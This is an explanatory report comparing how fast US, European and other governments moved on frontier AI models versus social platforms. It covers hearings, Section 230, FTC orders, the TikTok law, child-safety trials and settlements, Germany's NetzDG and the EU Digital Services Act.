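# How quickly governments turned to frontier AI compared with social platforms

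## What is compared and how speed is measured

In 2023, US senators said that government had acted too late on social media and had a chance to act in time on artificial intelligence (AI). "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Richard Blumenthal said on 16 May 2023 (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Richard Durbin added that the abuse of children on social media had gone almost two decades without attention.

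OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, less than six months before that hearing. Facebook was nineteen years old by the time of the hearing. Whether the contrast holds depends on which government actions are counted and the date from which they are measured.

### Two kinds of product

A social platform is a service that hosts and ranks what its users post, such as MySpace, Facebook, YouTube or TikTok. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares social media with chatbots feature by feature. A platform connects users to one another and keeps serving content for as long as they stay, while a chatbot talks with the user directly and usually gives one answer per request. Platforms tend to moderate a post after it has appeared,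 while developers train a model beforehand to refuse certain requests. Appel concludes that, for regulation, these are mostly differences of degree. That may be right for content moderation, the paper's subject, but platforms and models differ more in the timing of a release.

A platform has no single release. Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck wrote in *Development and Deployment at Facebook* that "sites like Facebook will never be completed." At the time they describe, Facebook had just passed a billion users, and its engineers submitted new code up to 500 times a day. A weekly update on Tuesday afternoons carried thousands of changes to the public site, and smaller updates went out twice a day on other workdays. A tool named Gatekeeper controlled who saw each feature, for example by country or age group. When Facebook built its chat service, it first ran the system on dummy messages hidden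 from users, and turned on the visible part later. Updates then became more frequent. Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* describes a system, complete by April 2017, that sent out tens to hundreds of changes every few hours, very few of them noticeable to users. Instagram deployed its server code 30 to 50 times a day.

To stop a harmful change to such a service, a government would first have to notice it. Feitelson and colleagues say that even the company could easily miss a small fault in the ranking function that wrongly puts some stories above others. Once somebody has found the problem, the remedy may be simple, since a company with a tool like Gatekeeper can turn off one feature in one country.

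A model does have a launch day. Its developer trains it, and then decides who may use it and how. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels of access:

- fully closed
- gradual or staged access
- hosted access, where the public uses the model on a website
- access through the cloud or an API (a connection for other companies' software)
- downloadable access
- fully open

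*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this scheme and two related ones as decisions that a developer makes about its own interface. Government has no part in these decisions unless a law gives it one.

A model can have several launch dates. OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that month, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion, as the last step of what its *GPT-2 1.5B release* calls a staged release. The most important date in this report is the general release, when a developer opens a model to the public rather than giving chosen users a limited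 preview.

### What a government can do

Government action runs from talk to a veto, and only some of it reaches the release date.

| Step | Example | Can it move a release date? |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing or summit | The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 | Not by itself |
| Voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces | Seven AI companies' promise to the White House in July 2023 to test models before release | Only if the company lets it |
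| Disclosure duty, a legal duty to report or publish something | California's SB 53, under which large developers must publish their safety frameworks | No, the company still picks the date |
| Power to withdraw a product | The Italian privacy regulator's order against ChatGPT in spring 2023 | Yes, after launch |
| Prior approval, a rule that nobody may release a product until an authority clears it | China's registration rule for public chatbots | Yes, before launch |

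The milder steps may still have indirect effects. A company that expects a strict law might wait for it or hurry to launch first. Such effects are hard to date, because outsiders rarely know when the company had planned to launch. There is also some reason to doubt promises that carry no penalty. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a US programme for sharing information on cyber threats. A significant number of businesses signed up, but a 2020 inspector general's report found that few had shared anything useful.

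The power to withdraw a model works when the developer runs it on its own servers, because the developer can cut off access. An order to the developer cannot bring back copies that people have already downloaded.

### Three dates

Three dates make the cases comparable.

The *first formal attention* is the day a public body first takes up the product in an official proceeding, such as a hearing, inquiry or summit. It is the easiest milestone to reach and imposes no obligations.

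The *first binding duty in force* is the first day on which a company could break a rule written for its kind of product. Laws that bind every business, such as those on fraud, do not count, since they covered platforms and chatbots from the start. The day a law is proposed or signed does not count either. These dates can be far apart, as they are for the European Union's AI Act. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) reports that the European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, that the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, and that its provisions take effect between six and 36 months after publication. Counted from ChatGPT's launch, the delay is minus 19 months to the proposal, about 15 months to the vote, and longer to the first duties.

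The *first hold on release* is the first day a government act keeps a product from the public or withdraws it after launch. For this date, the act can rest on any law, including privacy law. A developer's own decision to wait does not count, so this date stays blank even though OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nearly nine months.

### Where the clock starts

The intervals depend heavily on the starting point. The table below uses only the first of the three dates, formal attention, and covers only the US Congress. It includes an early hearing and a famous one for each kind of product. For platforms, the early hearing was in June 2006, when a House subcommittee heard from social networking companies about child safety. The famous ones were in April 2018, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified. For AI, the early hearing was in June 2019, when OpenAI testified in Congress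 about synthetic media, including machine-written text, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The famous one was in May 2023.

| Starting point | To the early hearing | To the famous hearing |
|---|---|---|
| MySpace, August 2003 | 2 years 10 months | 14 years 8 months |
| Facebook, February 2004 | 2 years 4 months | 14 years 2 months |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 4 months | 4 years 3 months |
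| GPT-3, June 2020 | already past | 2 years 11 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | already past | 5½ months |

The Zuckerberg hearings came 170 months after Facebook's launch, while Congress held a hearing on AI five and a half months after ChatGPT's release. By that measure, Congress was about thirty times quicker with AI. It was slower with AI if the comparison uses the 2006 hearing for Facebook, 28 months after launch, and counts from the release of GPT-3, the larger successor to GPT-2, which came 35 months before the AI hearing. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares a late Facebook hearing with a prompt AI one, and the second starts counting before most people had heard of the technology.

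There is a good case for starting at ChatGPT's launch. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, told the hearing that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". GPT-3 was by then almost three years old, so the hearing was evidently prompted by a product that anyone could try. Hardly anyone at OpenAI foresaw this. OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview" for gathering feedback. According to an account posted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Staff who did know bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days, whereas Facebook had taken about ten months.

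Speed can also be measured from GPT-2, because governments had a warning by then. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, 45 months before ChatGPT, it asked governments to monitor the social impact of AI more systematically and to measure how the capabilities of such systems progressed. ChatGPT is the right starting point for measuring how fast governments reacted to a mass product, and GPT-2 for measuring how long they had to prepare.

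Facebook's starting date is also open to dispute. In February 2004 it admitted only Harvard students, and it did not open to the general public until September 2006. Counting from the later date shortens the time to the Zuckerberg hearings to 11 years and 7 months. The child-safety hearing took place before that general release. The contrast with ChatGPT is smaller when measured from 2006, but still large.

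### Why law tends to come late, and the risk of coming early

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" to mean that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). Old rules may then apply to products they no longer fit, or new products may have no rules at all. Some of this slowness is deliberate. Durbin reminded the May 2023 hearing that the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down" and to resist public sentiment. Reuel and Undheim note that people value stable law because it is predictable, so legislators tend to pass an act and leave it unchanged for five or ten years, or permanently.

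The British scholar David Collingridge described a different difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, when society could still control it, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control becomes harder because businesses and users have by then arranged their affairs around the technology, and many want it left as it is.

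The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma call for different remedies, although Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. A legislature that could pass a statute in a week would have no pacing problem, but in a technology's first year it still would not know what the statute should forbid. The two problems often appear together, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both to generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely.

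On Collingridge's account, governments left the platforms alone because the harms were not yet visible. Opinion polls fit this to some degree. CSIS reports that in 2015, eleven years after Facebook's launch, 74 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. Blumenthal's diagnosis was harsher. At a second AI hearing, in July 2023, he said that the mistake on social media had been "to delay and disregard the danger", which implies that the danger had been seen (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). The 2006 hearing supports him at least on child safety, since Congress had heard of the problem within three years of MySpace's launch. If he is right, early attention to a harm does not guarantee that a law will soon follow.

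*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that industrial countries have managed air pollution, civil aviation and nuclear power fairly well despite the dilemma. Regulators could foresee what a new engine would emit because the chemistry was familiar, and in aviation and nuclear power they could build layers of precaution into a small number of facilities or standard designs. Control often lagged and then caught up. The article also lists kinds of risk that have been handled badly, including those that depend on how people and societies respond to an innovation and those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". Social platforms fit the first description and general-purpose AI fits the second, so the record with aircraft and power stations offers limited reassurance about either.

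Governments that move early risk writing a law that fits the wrong thing. The EU was early by any count, with a draft law in 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems into tiers by the risk of their use. Reuel and Undheim explain that general-purpose models did not fit these tiers because they have no single use. Negotiators had to add a clause for them midway, which is now the part of the law that matters most for frontier models, and they could add it only because the talks were still open. Reuel and Undheim argue that if such models had taken off after enactment, the act might have been largely ineffective for them.

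OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is a smaller case of early caution, by a company rather than a government. It yielded evidence that 72 percent of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI also found that automatic detectors were not accurate enough for practical use. By August 2019, however, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, so holding back one developer's product allowed some months of study and could not have allowed much more.

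*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge himself thought the dilemma could be overcome. His advice, in Genus and Stirling's summary, was to keep options open, choose technologies that tolerate error, and prefer decisions that can be corrected later. By that standard, a short hold on a model that runs on its developer's servers is fairly safe even if it proves to be a mistake, because the government can lift it. Reuel and Undheim similarly want legislation to set binding minimum standards that lawmakers revise as evidence comes in. They concede that companies would face more uncertainty about the rules and that each revision would give industry another chance to influence them in its favor.

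## Social platforms in the United States, 1996 to 2026

Section 230, the main American law on social platforms, is older than any of them. Congress added it to the Communications Act in February 1996, seven and a half years before MySpace opened, to protect websites from lawsuits over what their users post. *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* (Holmes, 2023) describes the text as mostly unchanged since 1996.

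### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York court ruling against Prodigy, an online service whose message boards carried a user's allegedly defamatory statement. The court held Prodigy responsible as a publisher because it exercised "editorial control" over its boards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*, Prodigy screened messages with software and relied on "Board Leaders" to remove those that broke its guidelines. Four years earlier, another court had cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not review its forums. A company that moderated its boards therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that did not.

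The statute removed that risk with two rules. One bars courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The other protects a website that in good faith removes material it finds objectionable. Together, they let a company moderate as much or as little as it likes.

A court facing a lawsuit over a user's post works through a three-part test, which the Congressional Research Service's *How Broad A Shield?* sets out:

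1. Is the defendant a provider or user of an "interactive computer service"? Almost any website qualifies.
2. Did somebody else provide the information behind the claim?
3. Would the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information?

If all three answers are yes, the claim fails. The leading case is *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). An anonymous user of America Online (AOL) had advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received threats, complained to AOL and then sued it for being slow to remove the posts. The appeals court ruled for AOL. It reasoned that deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's job, so AOL was immune even after Zeran complained. Courts later dismissed claims of negligence and housing discrimination as well as defamation, according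 to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). The immunity does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

Section 230 made light regulation the default. It blocked many of the lawsuits through which injured customers in other industries get courts to raise the standard of care gradually, often before any legislature acts. It also overrides state laws that conflict with it. No regulator filled the gap. Brannon and Gallo (2021) note in *Congressional Approaches on Section 230 and Related Legislation* that most federal agencies generally do not regulate internet companies as a class, although antitrust, privacy and consumer-protection laws still apply to them. Imposing a duty specifically on platforms therefore usually required a new act of Congress. Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* lists numerous bills to change the section, and all those from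 the three Congresses between 2019 and January 2025 lapsed.

Congress made an early exception for children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a website to obtain a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the site is aimed at children that young or actually knows the user is under 13. The rule took effect in April 2000. Most platforms responded by banning younger children and asking new users for a date of birth. A child could get in by lying, and the platform could then say it had not known the child's age. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, found that Xanga, a blogging and social networking site, had opened 1.7 million accounts for people who gave an age under 13. Xanga paid a $1 million penalty in September 2006.

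### The hearings of 2006

By then Congress was already looking at social platforms. A House subcommittee held hearings on 27 and 28 June 2006 on the role of internet providers and social networking sites in keeping children safe. The FTC called on the sites to protect young visitors in its testimony, according to beSpacific's *Hearings on Social Networking and Internet Safety For Kids*. These were the latest of nine days of hearings over nine months on the exploitation of children online. Durbin's 2023 complaint of almost two decades of neglect is therefore wrong to suggest that Congress ignored the issue, though Congress may still have done too little about it.

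In May 2006, Michael Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the Deleting Online Predators Act. A second subcommittee took up the bill at a hearing on 11 July (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *H.R. 5319, The Deleting Online Predators Act of 2006*, 2006). Members accused MySpace of failing to protect minors and warned that, in CNET's words, "a legislative crackdown may be necessary" (quoted in NetFamilyNews, *Capitol Hill*, 2006). The House passed the bill by 410 votes to 15 on 26 July, eleven weeks after its introduction. Fred Upton of Michigan had opened the floor debate by citing the subcommittee's investigation in support of the bill (Congressional Record, 2006).

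The bill would have required schools and libraries that received a federal subsidy for internet access to block minors from social networking sites and chat rooms. Despite the anger at MySpace, it would have required nothing of the company. *Congress may clamp down on MySpace* (2006) reports that the bill defined social networking sites by whether they let users create web pages or profiles about themselves. Librarians objected that this definition was so broad it would include blogs and educational sites. The bill would also have left children free to use MySpace at home. The Senate never voted on it, and it died at the end of that Congress. In 2008 Congress passed a milder rule that requires subsidized schools to teach pupils about safe behavior on social networks.

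State attorneys general got more out of the companies by dealing with them directly. In January 2008 MySpace reached an agreement with the attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia. It promised to make the profiles of users under 18 private by default, to let parents register a child's email address so that nobody could use it to open an account, and to set up a task force on verifying ages. Texas refused to join because the agreement did not require age verification. Facebook made similar promises in May. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who later became a U.S. senator, was one of the two attorneys general who led the effort.

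The agreements were voluntary and changed default settings on services that were already running. The states could still threaten to sue. A year later, the task force reported that no single technology would solve the problem, and that bullying by other young people was a more common danger than adult predators. That finding undercut the 2006 bill, which had aimed at predators. It also supports Collingridge's account of early regulation, because Congress had noticed the new product quickly but partly misjudged the harm.

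### The FTC's orders against Facebook

The FTC issued the first federal order with lasting force over Facebook under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices and covers almost every business. In November 2011 the Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. For example, in December 2009 the company had changed its site and, without warning, made public information that some users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends.

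Facebook settled without paying anything, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can fine a company that later breaks an order, so the order is what creates the threat. This one, which became final in August 2012 and was to last 20 years, required Facebook to:

- stop misrepresenting how it protected users' information
- get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings
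- block access to a user's material within 30 days of the user's deleting the account
- run a privacy program and have an outside assessor check it every two years

Seven years later, in July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year, and to accept a new 20-year order. A quiz app had collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used it but were friends of people who had, and the data had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The FTC concluded that Facebook had deceived users about their control over such sharing. The Commission approved the deal by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenters, objected that it left intact the financial incentives that had led to the violations.

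Neither order gave the FTC a say over product launches. Under the first, Facebook could release any product as long as it kept its promises and asked for consent where the order required it. The company moved to its 2017 rapid release system while this order was in force. The 2019 order goes further by requiring Facebook itself to review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before release and keep a record of its decision. These reviews may well delay some features, though outsiders would have trouble telling.

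In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta, formerly Facebook, of breaking the 2019 order and proposed stricter terms. These would have barred Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program met every requirement. That would have been a form of prior approval, given by a private assessor instead of a government office. Meta challenged the proceeding in court.

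### Federal laws since April 2018

Because of the Cambridge Analytica affair, Zuckerberg also testified before two Senate committees on 10 April 2018 and a House committee the next day, mostly about privacy. Three notable bills that affect platforms have become law since the first hearing, but none deals with the privacy issues raised there. A general privacy bill cleared a House committee in 2022 by 53 votes to 2 but never reached the floor.

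President Trump signed the first of the three, known as FOSTA, on the second day of Zuckerberg's testimony. Congress had finished work on it in March, before the hearings began. FOSTA removes Section 230's protection from certain claims about sex trafficking and makes it a crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution. It also declares, in text reproduced in *§230. Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, that the section "was never intended to provide legal protection" to websites that unlawfully promote prostitution. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote, before the bill became law and without an order from any official. A change in liability can evidently lead a company to withdraw a product, including its lawful uses, faster than a prosecutor could force it to.

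The second law, which President Biden signed in April 2024, was about who owned a platform. It gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, 270 days to sell the app's American business. If ByteDance did not sell, app stores and hosting companies could no longer distribute or support TikTok in the United States. Congress cited the risk that China's government could obtain Americans' data or steer what they saw. Judges had blocked an earlier attempt, a 2020 executive order, before it took effect, but the Supreme Court upheld the statute on 17 January 2025.

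TikTok went dark for its American users late on 18 January 2025, hours before the ban took effect. It came back about 14 hours later, after Trump, who was to take office the next day, promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google kept it out of their app stores until 13 February. Trump then postponed enforcement several times, and in January 2026 a joint venture in which ByteDance holds less than 20 percent took over the American business. The government had finally removed a major platform from the US market, though only briefly. The law did not address whether the product was safe for the roughly 170 million Americans who used it by then.

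The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, comes closest to a general rule for platforms. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms that carry users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Platforms had a year to set up a removal procedure, so this duty began on 19 May 2026. The act regulates individual posts but not how products are designed or when they are released.

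### Instagram for children

The clearest case of American officials affecting a platform's launch was that of Instagram for children, and it involved no law. In March 2021 BuzzFeed News revealed that Facebook was planning a version of Instagram for children under 13, whom the main app excluded. Facebook said the new version would carry no advertising and would give parents control. The plan appeared legal, since COPPA allows a service for young children if their parents consent. Facebook had released Messenger Kids, a messaging app for the same age group, in December 2017 and kept it running despite a campaign by child-development experts to close it.

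The new app quickly drew opposition. Four members of Congress sent Zuckerberg questions in April 2021. In May, 44 attorneys general urged him to drop the plan, citing research on young people's mental health and Facebook's record of failing to protect children, but Facebook kept working on the app.

On 14 September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published findings from Facebook's internal research, which the employee Frances Haugen had leaked. According to one slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such problems, and that many teenagers in the same research found Instagram helpful. On 27 September Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, announced a pause in the development of Instagram Kids, three days before Facebook's head of safety was due to appear before a Senate subcommittee.

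Mosseri defended the project even as he paused it. He argued that children were already getting phones and lying about their age to join Instagram, so a version that parents could supervise would be better. Critics replied that the new app would mostly recruit younger children who were not on Instagram. Both claims may have been true, but without a launch nobody could measure which effect was larger.

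It is hard to say how much of this was the government's doing. The company kept to its plan through six months of letters, then changed its position within two weeks of the leak. But the leak mattered partly because a hearing was about to follow, and the attorneys general could also investigate and sue. They opened an investigation of Instagram that November, and dozens of states sued in October 2023. The length of the delay is also unknown, because Facebook had never announced a launch date. The pause was not binding. At a hearing in December 2021, Blumenthal asked Mosseri to make it permanent. Mosseri declined, promising only that no child aged 10 to 12 would get such an app without a parent's consent.

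### The Kids Online Safety Act

Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that had heard Haugen, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. Its main provision is a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps in designing their features to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. Supporters see this as a way to regulate the design of the product itself, which rules on individual posts do not address. Civil-liberties groups fear that platforms would protect themselves by hiding lawful material on subjects such as sexuality or depression, because a feature that recommends posts is hard to separate from the posts it recommends.

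The Senate passed the bill in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, but the House let it lapse. The two chambers moved further apart in the next Congress. On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own package on children's safety by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package left out the duty of care, which senators call essential. On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved Blumenthal's version and sent it to the full Senate (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Four and a half years after the bill was introduced, it still needed a vote by the full Senate and then a compromise with the House. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

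In November some senators were pursuing a narrower measure. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that Durbin and Hawley had put a proposal into the annual defense bill that would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Durbin, who was about to retire, had "a few weeks left" in the Senate to see it through.

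### The trials over addictive design

Lawsuits have gone further than legislation because lawyers found a way around Section 230. They focused on the third part of the courts' test, whether a claim treats the company as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat, arguing that a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video encouraged reckless driving. An appeals court let the case proceed because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a faulty product and their claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. Thousands of later plaintiffs have made similar arguments about features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keep showing new material without a stopping point.

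The first of these cases to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026, when jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. It was Meta's second defeat in two days, after a verdict in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict in June. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). That appeal has not yet settled whether design claims fall outside Section 230.

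The states' lawsuit against Meta produced a much larger result. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the settlement at up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta owes most of the rest only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable restrictions and payments. Texas settled separately for about $1 billion. The full $17.1 billion is roughly one month of Meta's 2025 revenue, which PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* gives as $201 billion.

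The terms reach into the product in a way that no federal statute does. Smalley (2026), in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion*, lists the main ones for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day on Meta's apps
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
- no view of "likes" on their own posts
- the choice of a feed that an algorithm has not personalized

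Meta also has a year to start telling children, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy. An outside auditor will inspect its data and internal documents, but Meta does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not address infinite scroll, one of the features central to the lawsuits. A court had to approve the settlement through a consent judgment, which would make the limits legally binding, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains.

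Most of the other cases that have ended did so before a verdict. A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims, stopped during jury selection. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both teenagers and that Meta did so in October. Snap followed on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Thousands of suits by families, school districts and local governments remain. In a different kind of case, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta in October to pay $25 billion after a jury found it had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal.

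### The three dates

The US government first gave social platforms formal attention on 27 June 2006. The first hold on release came on 19 January 2025, when the TikTok law took effect. TikTok shut down its US service a few hours earlier, but it did so because of the law.

The first binding duty is harder to pick, but at the federal level the removal rule of the Take It Down Act was the first written for platforms in general. COPPA is older than the platforms and, like FOSTA, covers many kinds of websites. The TikTok law's ban applied to app stores and hosting companies. Some states acted earlier. California required large social media companies to report on their content policies from January 2024, although X, formerly Twitter, sued and the state later gave up part of the requirement.

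| Milestone | Date | After MySpace's launch | After Facebook's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal attention | 27 June 2006 | 2 years 10 months | 2 years 4 months |
| First binding duty in force (federal) | 19 May 2026 | 22 years 9 months | 22 years 3 months |
| First hold on release | 19 January 2025 | 21 years 5 months | 20 years 11 months |

Counting California's rule as the first duty would shorten Facebook's interval to 19 years and 11 months. For the hold, TikTok's own launch is arguably a fairer starting point. The app launched under that name in the United States in August 2018, which makes the interval about six and a half years.

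## Social platforms in Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union adopted the e-Commerce Directive, its counterpart to Section 230, in June 2000, more than three years before MySpace launched. Like Section 230, the directive protects websites from liability for what their users post, but a company can lose that protection by ignoring a complaint.

### The e-Commerce Directive

Article 14 of the directive (text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) covers any service that stores information for its users. Such a host is not liable for illegal material if it has no "actual knowledge" of it. Once the host learns of the material, it keeps its immunity only if it "acts expeditiously to remove or to disable access". Hosts usually learn of such material through complaints. Kenneth Zeran, whose complaints did not make AOL liable under Section 230, would have had a stronger case in Europe.

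Article 15 bars member states from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store or to search it for illegal activity. Courts may still order a host to end a particular infringement, though such an order can come close to requiring general monitoring. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian court could order Facebook to remove an insult to the politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek and posts that repeated it in nearly the same words. The Court of Justice reasoned that software could find such posts without Facebook having to judge each one afresh.

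Article 4 of the directive also forbids member states to require prior authorisation for online services, so no member state could have made Facebook get a licence before opening in its territory. Under Article 3, a service is regulated mainly by the country where it is established. Other member states may restrict it only in specific cases and for listed reasons, such as protecting minors. Facebook and Google put their European headquarters in Ireland, which left the other governments with little power over them.

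### The voluntary principles of 2009

The European Commission, the EU's executive, took up social networks in April 2008, when it convened a task force of companies, researchers and child-welfare groups. The aim was guidelines "to be adopted voluntarily by the European industry" rather than a law, with the Commission as facilitator (European Commission, 2008). The Commission had brokered a similar agreement with mobile phone companies the year before.

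On 10 February 2009, 17 companies, including Facebook, MySpace and YouTube, signed the Safer Social Networking Principles. Social networks then had 41.7 million regular users in Europe, according to the European Commission (2009). The signatories promised to keep the private profiles of under-18s out of search results, to make privacy settings easy to find at all times, and to make it hard for children below a site's minimum age to register. Comms Business reports that they had until April to tell the Commission how they would do this.

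MySpace had made similar promises 13 months earlier to American attorneys general, who could sue, whereas the Commission had no penalty to threaten. A year later, when 20 companies had signed, just 40 percent had made under-18s' profiles visible only to friends by default, according to IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals. "I expect all companies to do more," said Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible.

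### Germany's deadlines

Germany also relied on promises from the companies at first. In 2015 its justice minister, Heiko Maas, got Facebook, Google and Twitter to agree to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. A government-backed youth-protection body tested them in early 2017 by reporting criminal posts as an ordinary user would. Google's YouTube removed 90 percent of the posts, Facebook 39 percent and Twitter 1 percent.

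The German parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, in June 2017. It set specific deadlines for removing posts, where the EU's E-Commerce Directive had said only "expeditiously". Social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. They also had to report regularly on how they handled complaints. Fines could reach €50 million, but only for systematic failures. Companies had until 1 January 2018 to set up their procedures.

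Critics of Germany's NetzDG feared that platforms would delete lawful posts to be safe, since the act punished them for leaving illegal posts up but not for removing legal ones. The platforms' early reports do not show mass deletion under the act. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27 percent of the roughly 215,000 items that users reported under it, and Twitter removed about one in ten. Facebook counted only 1,704 reported items. It had put the NetzDG form where few users would find it, and its report left out the much larger amount of content it removed under its own rules. In July 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report.

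In November 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an Austrian act similar to NetzDG, that under Article 3 of the directive a member state may not impose general duties on platforms based in another member state. By then an EU-wide law was replacing national laws of this kind, and Germany repealed most of NetzDG in May 2024.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in October 2022. It keeps the hosting immunity and the ban on general monitoring, and adds duties that grow with the size of the service. The heaviest duties apply to "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the "systemic risks" of their service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must also take reasonable steps against those risks and pay for an outside audit. The Commission enforces these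 duties itself and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission named the first very large platforms, including Facebook and TikTok, in April 2023, and their duties began at the end of August. Enforcement has been slow. The Commission issued its first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after opening the case. The fine was for matters such as paid "verified" badges that misled users, not the risks of the service as a whole. The Commission later fined AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, €550 million over illegal and unsafe products (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026).

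Most of the cases about product design were still at the stage of preliminary findings in late 2026, which lets the company reply before any decision:

| Preliminary finding in 2026 | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors |
| July | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram |
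| November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image |
| December | Meta | Scam advertisements |

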